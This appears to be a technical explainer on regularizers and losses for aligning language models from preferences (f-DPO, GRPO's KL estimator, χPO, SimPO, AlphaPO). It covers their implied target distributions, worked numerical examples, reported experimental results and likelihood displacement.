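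At $\alpha=0$ the weights are $0.5$, $0.3e^2\approx2.22$ and $0.2e^4\approx10.92$. They sum to 13.64, which gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

At $\alpha=1$ we need the $\Lambda$ above 2 that solves

$$0.5\left(\frac{0.5}{\Lambda}+\frac{0.3}{\Lambda-1}+\frac{0.2}{\Lambda-2}\right)=1.$$

Here $\Lambda\approx2.133$, and the target probabilities are 0.12, 0.13 and 0.75. The average reward under this target is 1.633, which equals $\Lambda-\beta$, as it should.

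At $\alpha=-1$, setting $\lambda$ to the reference's average reward, 0.7, would give the worst response a ratio of $1-0.7/0.5=-0.4$. A ratio can't be negative, so it is set to zero. Solving again with the other two responses gives $\lambda=0.9$, ratios of 1.2 and 3.2, and target probabilities of 0, 0.36 and 0.64 for the three responses.

The table repeats this for other values, listing the worst, middle and best response in that order:

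| $\alpha$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21, 0.22, 0.57 | 0.12, 0.13, 0.75 | 0.025, 0.029, 0.946 |
| 0.5 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.56 | 0.08, 0.13, 0.79 | 0.005, 0.010, 0.985 |
| 0 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 0.000000005, 0.00007, 0.9999 |
| −1 | 0.15, 0.39, 0.46 | 0, 0.36, 0.64 | 0, 0, 1 |

At $\beta=1$, forward KL puts the most probability of the four on the best response (the last entry in its row), so it is not simply the regularizer that covers more. Compared with reverse KL, it gives more probability to both the best and worst responses and less to those in the middle. Its slow tail dominates only as $\beta$ shrinks, and by $\beta=0.1$ it is the only one that keeps visible probability on the weaker responses. Chi-squared shows the opposite pattern, with the flattest target of the four at $\beta=1$ and all its probability on the best response at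 any $\beta$ up to 0.2.

GX-Chen and colleagues saw the same dependence in their 100-token toy problem with two high-reward peaks. Under either KL penalty, the policy had both peaks for some values of $\beta$ and only one for others.

The ratio rule for reverse KL has no counterpart here. What reward differences fix is the difference between link values:

$$f'(u_1)-f'(u_2)=\frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta}.$$

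With the log, that difference is the log of a ratio, so it alone determines the odds between two responses. With any other member of the family, the odds also depend on $\lambda$, and through it on every other response. For example, at $\beta=0.5$, the best response is 4.9 times as likely as the middle one under reverse KL, whether or not the worst response is included. Under forward KL, it is 5.7 times as likely with the worst response included and 3.2 times as likely without it.

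Equally rewarded answers keep the reference's proportions under every divergence, because equal rewards mean equal values of $f'$. GX-Chen and colleagues point this out for both directions of KL. With 0/1 rewards, the share of correct answers therefore determines the whole target, and changing the divergence changes only which $\beta$ produces a given share. Going from 10% correct to 90% took $\beta\approx0.228$ under reverse KL. It takes $\beta=0.1125$ under forward KL or chi-squared, and all three targets are identical. With such rewards in mathematics or coding, a new regularizer won't make rare correct solutions more likely relative to common ones.

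### A rare response with a high reward

The upper end of each curve matters most when the reward model likes something that the reference almost never produces. Suppose one response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. At $\beta=0.1$, the targets give the rare response:

| Regularizer | Probability of the rare response |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, $\alpha=1$ | 90% |
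| Reverse KL, $\alpha=0$ | 2.2% |
| Chi-squared, $\alpha=-1$ | 0.0011% |

Under forward KL, the best response's target probability hardly depends on how rare it is under the reference. Since $\Lambda$ must exceed the top reward, every response that is worse by at least $\Delta$ has a target-to-reference probability ratio below $\beta/\Delta$, and together these responses hold less than $\beta/\Delta$ of the target probability. Here $\beta/\Delta$ is 10%, so the best response gets more than 90% even if its reference probability is one in a billion.

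The forward-KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi)$, averages under the reference, so it penalizes the policy heavily for abandoning responses the reference produces often and very little for adopting responses the reference almost never produces. GX-Chen and colleagues note that if a higher-reward response has zero probability under the reference, the forward-KL optimum can still put probability on it.

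Forward KL only partly preserves diversity. It keeps the probability of low-reward responses from falling to zero, but it offers little protection against one odd response with an inflated score.

### What f-DPO's experiments found

The 2023 experiments used models that were small for the time. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. They compared f-DPO with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. f-DPO reached higher reward for a given divergence from the reference model, even though PPO was trained on the true reward.

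Putting a Jensen–Shannon or forward-KL penalty inside the reward also made PPO unstable. These penalties cover a much wider range of values than reverse KL, which made it hard for PPO to learn to predict the total reward. Applying the penalty separately in the loss helped. Reverse KL gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest.

The second experiment trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The trained models wrote 25 responses to each test prompt at temperature 1. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are not repeats, so a higher value means more varied responses.

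| Regularizer | Accuracy on preferences | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| $\alpha=0.3$ | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| $\alpha=0.7$ | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Variety clearly increases as accuracy falls. The forward-KL model's accuracy is close to the 50% that guessing would achieve, so it had learned little about preferences, and some of its variety may just reflect how little training changed it. Accuracy is lower at $\alpha=0.3$ than at $\alpha=0.5$, which suggests that gaps of a couple of points are noise.

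Sampling temperature affected distinct-2 far more than the choice of divergence did. Switching from reverse to forward KL raised distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.210, while raising the temperature of the reverse-KL model from 1 to 1.4 raised it to 0.657. High temperature also produces more nonsense, so the two changes are not interchangeable. A fair test would compare the divergences at equal quality, but these experiments compared them at the same settings.

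Accuracy on pairs also predicted text quality poorly. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Jensen–Shannon model beat the reverse-KL model on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, even though the reverse-KL model was more accurate on pairs. The Jensen–Shannon model also beat the α-divergence model, which did slightly better than the forward-KL model. f-DPO was comparable to PPO or better.

The last experiment concerned calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its rate of being right. Wang and colleagues prove that policies with a small divergence between them have similar expected calibration errors. For KL, the errors differ by at most $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This bound reaches 1 at a KL of 0.125 and is uninformative beyond that, because calibration error cannot exceed 1. In the experiment, calibration error rose during training under all the regularizers, and a larger $\beta$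 limited the rise.

### Forward-KL regularization is not forward-KL fitting

Fitting a policy to a fixed distribution $h$ by forward KL has a simple gradient:

$$-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(h\Vert\pi)=\sum_y h(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

Each response pulls on the policy in proportion to its probability under $h$, as in supervised learning on samples from $h$. With reward maximization and a forward-KL penalty, the gradient is instead

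$$\nabla J=\sum_y\big[\pi(y)\,r(y)+\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

The bracket now replaces $h$, but it contains the policy, so it changes at every step. Subtracting any multiple of $\pi(y)$ from the bracket leaves the gradient unchanged, because $\sum_y\pi\nabla\log\pi=0$, but this removes the dependence on $\pi$ only if all rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore find no fixed distribution for which the two gradients match in general.

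In the three-response example at $\beta=0.5$, a policy that starts at the reference has initial brackets of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.50, or 0.21, 0.38 and 0.42 when scaled to sum to 1. By the end of training, the brackets are proportional to the target, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.75. Supervised learning would use these final proportions from the first step.

The objective does still measure a distance to its target, only not a KL. Substituting $r=\beta f'(u^*)+\lambda$ into $J_f$, with $u^*=\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, shows that any policy falls short of the best possible score by

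$$J_f(\pi^*)-J_f(\pi)=\beta\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}\big[f(u)-f(u^*)-f'(u^*)(u-u^*)\big].$$

The bracket is the gap between $f$ and its tangent line at $u^*$, which is never negative for a convex $f$. Mathematicians call such a sum a Bregman divergence. For reverse KL it reduces to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$, the result from the standard derivation. For a forward-KL penalty it is

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}-1-\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right].$$

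For a chi-squared penalty (with the factor ½, and no response at zero probability), the fitting divergence is $\tfrac12\sum_y(\pi-\pi^*)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Reverse KL is therefore a special case, because its penalty and fitting divergence have the same form. Changing the penalty also changes the fitting divergence, usually to one that nobody deliberately chose.

These formulas describe reinforcement learning on the regularized objective. The f-DPO loss uses the same target but measures its errors on pairs.

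### GRPO's accidental forward KL

Some developers used a forward-KL regularizer without meaning to. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores each by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and subtracts a KL penalty. For a sampled response, with $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, the penalty is

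$$w-\log w-1.$$

The average of $w - 1 - \log w$ over samples from the policy is the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because $w$ averages to 1 and $-\log w$ averages to the KL. The $w-1$ term is there to reduce noise in the estimate.

The trouble starts when code differentiates the penalty as part of the loss. The true gradient of the average has two parts, since a change in the policy alters both the penalty on each response and how often each response occurs. Automatic differentiation of a sampled penalty sees only the first part:

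$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla(w-\log w-1)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(1-w)\nabla\log\pi\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}\nabla\log\pi.$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi)$, the forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that all of the regularization comes from the term added to reduce noise, because the gradient of $-\log w$ is zero on average. $\tfrac12(\log w)^2$ is a biased estimate of reverse KL, but its expected gradient is exactly that of reverse KL.

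In small problems with a known solution, policies trained on reward plus GRPO's penalty converged to $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\Lambda-r)$, the target at $\alpha=1$. They did not converge to the exponential target, however many samples were used per step.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) lists several other groups that reached the same conclusion and gives a fix, which is to multiply the penalty by $\pi(y)$ divided by a frozen copy of $\pi(y)$. This factor equals 1, so it leaves the penalty's value unchanged, but it restores the missing part of the gradient.

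What GRPO converges to also depends on its unusual reward. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, look for policies that further training would leave alone, ignoring the clipping that limits each update. Let $A(y)$ be the average standardized score of response $y$ in a group drawn from the policy, and $\bar A$ the mean of $A$ under the policy. Then

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-x(y)},\qquad x(y)=\frac{A(y)-\bar A}{\beta}.$$

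This is the $\alpha=1$ target with $A$ as the reward. It is only an implicit equation, because $A$ depends on the policy as well. (Both this paper and Tang and Munos call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi)$ "reverse".)

With two possible answers and groups of two, the equation has an explicit solution. Standardizing two rewards always gives +1 and −1, so only the winner counts. Let $\gamma$ be the better answer's chance of winning minus its chance of losing, and $p$ its reference probability. Its final probability is

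$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}+\sqrt{\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^2+\frac{4\beta p}{\gamma}}\,\right)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}.$$

At $\beta=0.04$, the default in Hugging Face's training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper, an answer that always wins ends up with 96.4% probability if the reference gave it 10%, and 96.0% if the reference gave it 0.1%, so the reference hardly matters. If the penalty were corrected to reverse KL, the same answer would get more than 99.99999% in both cases, so here the uncorrected penalty preserves some variety.

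With noisy rewards, it can do the opposite. If the better answer wins only 52.5% of comparisons and starts with a probability of 1%, GRPO's penalty raises that to 23%, while the corrected penalty raises it to 3.4%.

In very large groups, the better answer gets a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, or 99.8% at $\beta=0.04$, however small its lead in reward. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by it. The standard deviation shrinks as the policy concentrates, so the penalty weakens when it is most needed. Correcting the penalty and dropping this division restores the standard exponential target, but making only the first change can leave two optimal policies in the large-group limit.

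These results treat a response as a single choice, but GRPO applies its penalty to each token. The policy generates the tokens that precede each one, whereas forward KL over whole responses would require the reference to generate them. Tang and Munos show that the token-level gradient is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. The $\alpha=1$ target therefore describes GRPO's behaviour only approximately for long answers.

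### χPO and the case for chi-squared

The KL penalty is meant to prevent over-optimization, in which reward-model scores rise while the responses get worse. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak for this and that chi-squared divergence is the right measure to limit.

Their argument starts from where the data come from. Labelers compare responses sampled from the reference, so a fitted reward model is accurate on average for the reference's responses. Write $e(y)$ for its error on response $y$. The average error on another policy's responses satisfies

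$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u\,|e|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]},$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second root is the error on familiar ground. The first is the factor by which moving to a new policy can magnify it, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u^2]$ equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared penalty thus charges a policy directly for relying on rewards that the data don't support.

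KL divergence can be very small even when this danger is large. The reverse-KL target that gave 2.2% to a one-in-a-million response has a KL divergence of only 0.19 from the reference, but a chi-squared divergence of about 464. Errors in the reward model could be about 20 times as large under that target as on the training data.

Pure chi-squared fails the f-DPO condition, so Huang and colleagues add the two penalties together. The derivative of $\tfrac12(u-1)^2+u\log u$ is, up to a constant that cancels, the mixed link

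$$\phi(u)=u+\log u.$$

χPO is DPO with this link, plus clipping of extreme reward differences. The log term dominates when $u$ is small and keeps every response's probability above zero, which makes the pairwise loss valid. The linear term dominates when $u$ is large. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the ratio $u$ can reach about $1+R/\beta$ under the mixed penalty, up to a constant factor, and about $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL alone. The log term can have any positive weight up to 1 without affecting the guarantees.

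A small construction shows the difference. One safe response has a reference probability of ½ and a reward of ½. Two rare responses each have a probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0. Every other response has a reward of 0. In roughly one dataset in seven, neither rare response appears, so there is no evidence about which is better, and the fitted reward model may favor the wrong one.

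With $n=1000$, $\beta=1/(2\log n)\approx0.072$ and the wrong reward model, the KL target gives the worthless response and the safe one 50% each. The mixed target gives the worthless response about 0.4%. Raising $\beta$ would protect the KL target from the wrong reward model too, but it would also give more probability to the mediocre responses.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a general guarantee. Given enough data and a suitable $\beta$, χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the reference covers adequately. The shortfall shrinks like $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs and $C$ is one plus the chi-squared divergence of the comparison policy from the reference. The comparable bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, which makes them too loose to be useful for a language model.

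The guarantee assumes that Bradley–Terry holds and that the model can represent the mixed target, and it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities that developers don't know. The same paper proves that no method can have a guarantee of this kind without the Bradley–Terry assumption, if preferences can be cyclic.

The experiment is modest. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The win rates, averaged over three runs, were:

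| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapses when the penalty is weak or training is long, and χPO mostly does not. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because at the same $\beta$, χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the full KL penalty, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference. With each method at its best setting, the scores are 56.5% and 55.8%, a gap within the noise. The results support the claim that χPO is less sensitive to a bad choice of $\beta$, but they don't show that it writes better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

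Its target also does not promote variety. The mixed penalty limits how far a response's probability can rise, but the log term still lets the probability of poor responses fall exponentially. Forward KL makes the probability of poor responses fall slowly and barely limits how far the probability of good ones can rise. A power link with a single exponent, such as the one AlphaPO later used without a reference policy, changes both ends of the curve at once.

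## AlphaPO: a power reward with length normalization and no reference model

AlphaPO applies the power link to SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) addresses a mismatch in DPO, whose implicit reward compares the policy with the reference even though the trained model generates text from its own probabilities alone. The paper reports that in almost half of the training pairs a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, the model still gave the losing response the higher average log-probability per token.

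SimPO uses that average as the reward:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)=\beta\log p(y),\qquad p(y)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $p$ is the geometric mean of their probabilities. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so without the division by length, a long winner can outscore a short loser only if training inflates the probability of long sequences. Meng and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. When they removed the division by length, a Mistral 7B model's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text.

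SimPO also asks the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a target margin $\gamma$, so the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\gamma\big).$$

### The power reward

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, kept this loss and replaced the log with the power function from f-DPO:

$$r_\alpha(x,y)=\beta\,\frac{1-p(y)^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

The numbering of $\alpha$ is the same as before, and SimPO is the case $\alpha=0$. The table gives the reward divided by $\beta$ at three values of $p$:

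| $\alpha$ | $r_\alpha/\beta$ | $p=0.8$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1-1/p$ | −0.25 | −1 | −9 |
| 0.25 | $4(1-p^{-1/4})$ | −0.23 | −0.76 | −3.1 |
| 0 | $\log p$ | −0.22 | −0.69 | −2.3 |
| −1 | $p-1$ | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The curves nearly coincide when the model assigns high probability to the tokens, and they separate as $p$ falls. Since $p$ never exceeds 1, the reward is never positive.

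Gupta and colleagues list three differences from f-DPO. AlphaPO normalizes by length. It allows any $\alpha$, whereas f-DPO needs $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the unknown constants to cancel. It also performs best at a nonzero $\alpha$, whereas no α-divergence in the f-DPO experiments beat standard DPO. The freedom to choose any $\alpha$ is a smaller gain than it sounds, because AlphaPO defines its reward directly instead of deriving it from a penalized objective, so it has no constants to cancel. Gupta and colleagues do not list the missing reference policy, which SimPO had already dropped and which changes the target a great deal.

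### The target it implies

Gupta and colleagues do not give a target distribution, but a short derivation supplies one. Suppose that $\gamma=0$, that people choose according to Bradley–Terry with true rewards $r^*$, and that the policy predicts the choice probability for every pair correctly. Then $r_\alpha$ and $r^*$ have the same differences, so $r_\alpha(x,y)=r^*(y)+c$, with one constant $c$ per prompt. Solving for the policy gives

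$$\pi(y\mid x)=\left[1-\frac{\alpha\,(r^*(y)+c)}{\beta}\right]^{-|y|/\alpha},$$

or $e^{|y|(r^*(y)+c)/\beta}$ at $\alpha=0$. The constant must make the probabilities sum to 1.

Assume there are at least two possible responses and their length is capped, so that their number is finite. For $\alpha\ge0$, exactly one $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. At $c=-\max r^*$, the best response alone has probability 1, so the sum exceeds 1, and it falls smoothly to zero as $c$ decreases.

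For negative $\alpha$ a solution may not exist. The reward can only lie between $-\beta/|\alpha|$ and 0, so the spread of the true rewards must be at most $\beta/|\alpha|$. The total probability must also be at most 1 when $c$ is low enough to give the worst response zero probability. For three one-token responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 at $\alpha=-1$, the rewards fit into the range once $\beta\ge2$, but at $\beta=2.5$ the lowest possible total is 1.2. A solution first exists at $\beta=3$, with probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

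AlphaPO implies a different distribution from f-DPO, although the bracket in its reward looks similar. AlphaPO's reward raises $\pi$ to the power $-\alpha/|y|$, so responses of different lengths would need different functions $f$, but an f-divergence has only one. If every response had $n$ tokens, AlphaPO's reward would match f-DPO's link for a uniform reference and an index of $\alpha/n$, after rescaling $\beta$. For $\alpha=0.25$ and 200 tokens, that index is 0.00125. AlphaPO at $\alpha=1$ therefore does not regularize with forward KL, and the α-divergence is only an analogy for the shape of the curve. An appendix to the AlphaPO paper restores the reference, which effectively gives each response its own $\beta$, but the exponent still depends on length.

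*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a different method from AlphaPO with an unrelated $\alpha$, describes SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference, and the margin $\gamma$ as the constant gap between the reference's log-probabilities for winner and loser. But a distribution that is uniform over responses gives both the same probability, so the gap is zero. If the distribution is uniform over tokens, the gap disappears after length normalization. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) gives a sounder derivation by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which yields a target proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ and a log link with no reference. It treats length normalization and the margin as practical additions that this derivation does not explain.

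Among responses with equal rewards, the AlphaPO target favors shorter ones. Equal rewards imply an equal geometric mean token probability $p$, so at $p=0.5$ a response of 110 tokens is 1,024 times less likely than one of 100 tokens. Under f-DPO, the ratio of their probabilities would be the same as under the reference model.

Length also sharpens preferences. Take two 200-token responses that people choose between 70:30, with $\beta=2.5$ and $p=0.5$ for the preferred one:

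| $\alpha$ | $p$ of the other response | Target odds in favour of the preferred one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | $4\times10^{13}$ |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | $8\times10^{23}$ |
| 0 | 0.36 | $3\times10^{29}$ |
| −1 | 0.16 | $2\times10^{98}$ |

A small difference per token compounds 200 times. A positive $\alpha$ reduces this effect, but not nearly enough to bring the odds back to 70:30. DPO is no less extreme at $\beta=0.01$, the value Gupta and colleagues used for their DPO baseline, since it multiplies the reference's odds by about $6\times10^{36}$.

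Only the reward keeps nonsense improbable in the target distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^n$ strings of $n$ tokens, so a random string needs $p$ below 1/100,000, or such strings will together take up all the probability. For SimPO at $\beta=2.5$, their reward would have to be about 27 lower than that of a response with $p=0.5$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then have to prefer ordinary text by more than 500 billion to one, and no dataset records preferences that strong. In DPO, the reference model already gives random strings almost no probability.

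Trained SimPO models do not write random strings, so they must stop well short of this target. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model stays fairly small, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. They also warn that in principle the model could degenerate even with a low loss.

Çağatan and Akgün trained a policy on responses it generated itself, with an entropy bonus in place of a reference model. Every such run with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model over-optimized the reward and failed to beat the starting model, while KL-regularized training stayed stable at a learning rate ten times higher. They suggest that the fixed dataset and the margin stand in for a reference model when SimPO trains offline.

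### Bounded rewards and inflated gaps

The bounded reward range at negative $\alpha$ also limits how strong a preference the model can represent for any pair. At $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=2.5$, two rewards can differ by at most 2.5, so the limit is $\sigma(2.5)$, or 92%. At $\alpha=-2$ with the same $\beta$, it is 78%. A 95:5 preference requires a gap of 2.94, which neither setting allows, so training would keep pushing the two rewards apart without ever fitting the preference.

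Negative $\alpha$ fails f-DPO's condition on the slope at zero for the same reason. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the f-DPO loss is valid exactly when this condition holds, even if $f$ is not convex, assuming only that $f$ is smooth and that the slope has a limit.

The margin distorts preferences at every $\alpha$. Suppose a share $P$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $d$ be the difference between their implicit rewards. The average loss is

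$$-P\log\sigma(d-\gamma)-(1-P)\log\sigma(-d-\gamma).$$

With $\gamma=0$ the minimum is at the true log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Setting the derivative to zero for a general $\gamma$ gives

$$e^{d}=\frac{(2P-1)+\sqrt{(2P-1)^2+4P(1-P)e^{-2\gamma}}}{2(1-P)e^{-\gamma}}.$$

For a 70:30 preference the results are:

| $\gamma$ | Optimal gap $d$ | Preference this gap stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 70:30 |
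| 0.25 | 0.96 | 72:28 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 81:19 |
| 2.5 | 2.80 | 94:6 |
| 5 | 5.29 | 99.5:0.5 |

AlphaPO worked best with a margin $\gamma$ of 0.25 on Mistral, 2.5 on Llama 3 and 5 on Gemma 2, though a second Llama 3 setup used $\gamma=3$. A 50/50 preference stays 50/50 at any margin, but every other preference becomes stronger. At the Llama 3 setting with $\gamma=2.5$, $\beta$ is also 2.5, so with $\alpha=-1$ the winner's reward could never exceed the loser's by more than the margin.

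With three or more responses, the inflated gaps are also inconsistent. If A beats B 70:30 and B beats C 70:30, Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C about 84:16. At $\gamma=1$, the best gaps are 1.43 for A over B, 1.43 for B over C and 2.53 for A over C, but the first two add up to 2.86. No set of rewards gives all three gaps, so training reaches a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The target derived above therefore holds only at $\gamma=0$.

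Developers accept this distortion because it improves benchmark scores. Setting $\gamma=0$ lowered SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for the Mistral base model, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% for the instruction-tuned one. As Meng and colleagues raised $\gamma$, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, its win rate rose and then fell, and the average log-likelihood of winning responses dropped.

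### Likelihood displacement

That drop is an example of likelihood displacement, in which training makes the preferred responses less likely even as the loss falls. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, which can grow while both responses lose probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

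They produced both kinds by running DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the tokens that gained notably were other spellings of "yes". When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

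The effect also occurred in safety training, when Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other responses. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations. Removing those pairs prevented the damage better than adding a term that directly raises the winner's likelihood. Mathematics is also vulnerable because few answers are correct, so displaced probability is likely to move to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies in which DPO tended to hurt performance on mathematics and reasoning.

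Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, attribute displacement to the loss not depending on anything outside the pair. They reduce it by adding a penalty that keeps the pair's combined length-normalized probability near its starting value. They also found that a few tokens account for much of the displacement. In a Llama 3.1 model trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities moved by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10.

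Pipano and colleagues look for the cause of displacement in the regularizer instead. They call $f$ displacement-resistant if its minimum lies at $u\ge1$. DPO uses $u\log u$, which has its minimum at $1/e\approx0.37$, so it fails their test. But $u\log u-u+1$ has its minimum at 1 and gives the same DPO loss, because the two derivatives differ only by a constant that cancels. The test therefore can't explain why DPO displaces probability, though the new loss they built with it may still have merit.

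### When the preferred response gains probability

Gupta and colleagues derive a condition for a single pair under very small gradient steps, and it is easiest to read in terms of log-probabilities. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ and $\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ with respect to the model's weights. A step changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to

$$\frac{p_w^{-\alpha}}{|y_w|}\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\frac{p_l^{-\alpha}}{|y_l|}\langle g_w,g_l\rangle.$$

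The first term is the direct push upward. The second is a side effect of pushing the loser down, which drags the winner with it if the two gradients point in similar directions. The winner does not lose probability as long as

$$\left(\frac{p_l}{p_w}\right)^{\alpha}\ge\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{|y_w|}{|y_l|}\cdot\frac{\langle g_w,g_l\rangle}{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}.$$

If $\kappa$ is zero or negative, this holds at every $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$ the left side is 1, so SimPO lowers the winner's probability whenever $\kappa>1$. Razin and colleagues' similarity score has a matching structure, since it is the inner product of the two responses' representations minus the squared length of the winner's representation.

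For positive $\kappa$, the threshold is $\alpha_0=-\log\kappa/m$, where $m=\log p_w-\log p_l$. (The formula in the paper has one ratio inverted.) The winner gains probability when $\alpha\le\alpha_0$ if the model already ranks it higher ($m>0$), and when $\alpha\ge\alpha_0$ if the model ranks the pair wrongly ($m<0$).

Suppose $\kappa=1.1$. With $m=-0.5$ the threshold is 0.19, so $\alpha=0.25$ raises the winner's likelihood where SimPO would lower it. With $m=0.5$ the threshold is −0.19, so both lower it, and $\alpha=0.25$ is further from the values that would raise it. A positive $\alpha$ therefore helps with pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, which are common early in training. In the experiments, the winners' likelihood rose during the first tenth of the single pass over the data at every $\alpha$ above −2.

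The size of the steps also depends on $\alpha$. Gupta and colleagues prove that the gradient vanishes as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity. As $\alpha$ goes to plus infinity, it vanishes for correctly ranked pairs and grows without limit for wrongly ranked ones. They illustrate this with one-token responses that have log-probabilities of −1 and −2, $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0$, and a weight that changes both probabilities at the same rate (the paper gives the winner's rate as 0, but its numbers use 1). The gradient sizes are:

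| $\alpha$ | Pair ranked correctly | Pair ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1.26 | 3.41 |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 7.05 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 46.77 |
| 2 | 0.00000002 | 383.34 |

At a large positive $\alpha$, pairs that the model already ranks correctly have almost no effect on training, which limits how far training can drive the two responses apart. But 0.25, the value that did best for two of the three models, is too small for this. In the illustration, the gradient at 0.25 on the correctly ranked pair is larger than SimPO's.

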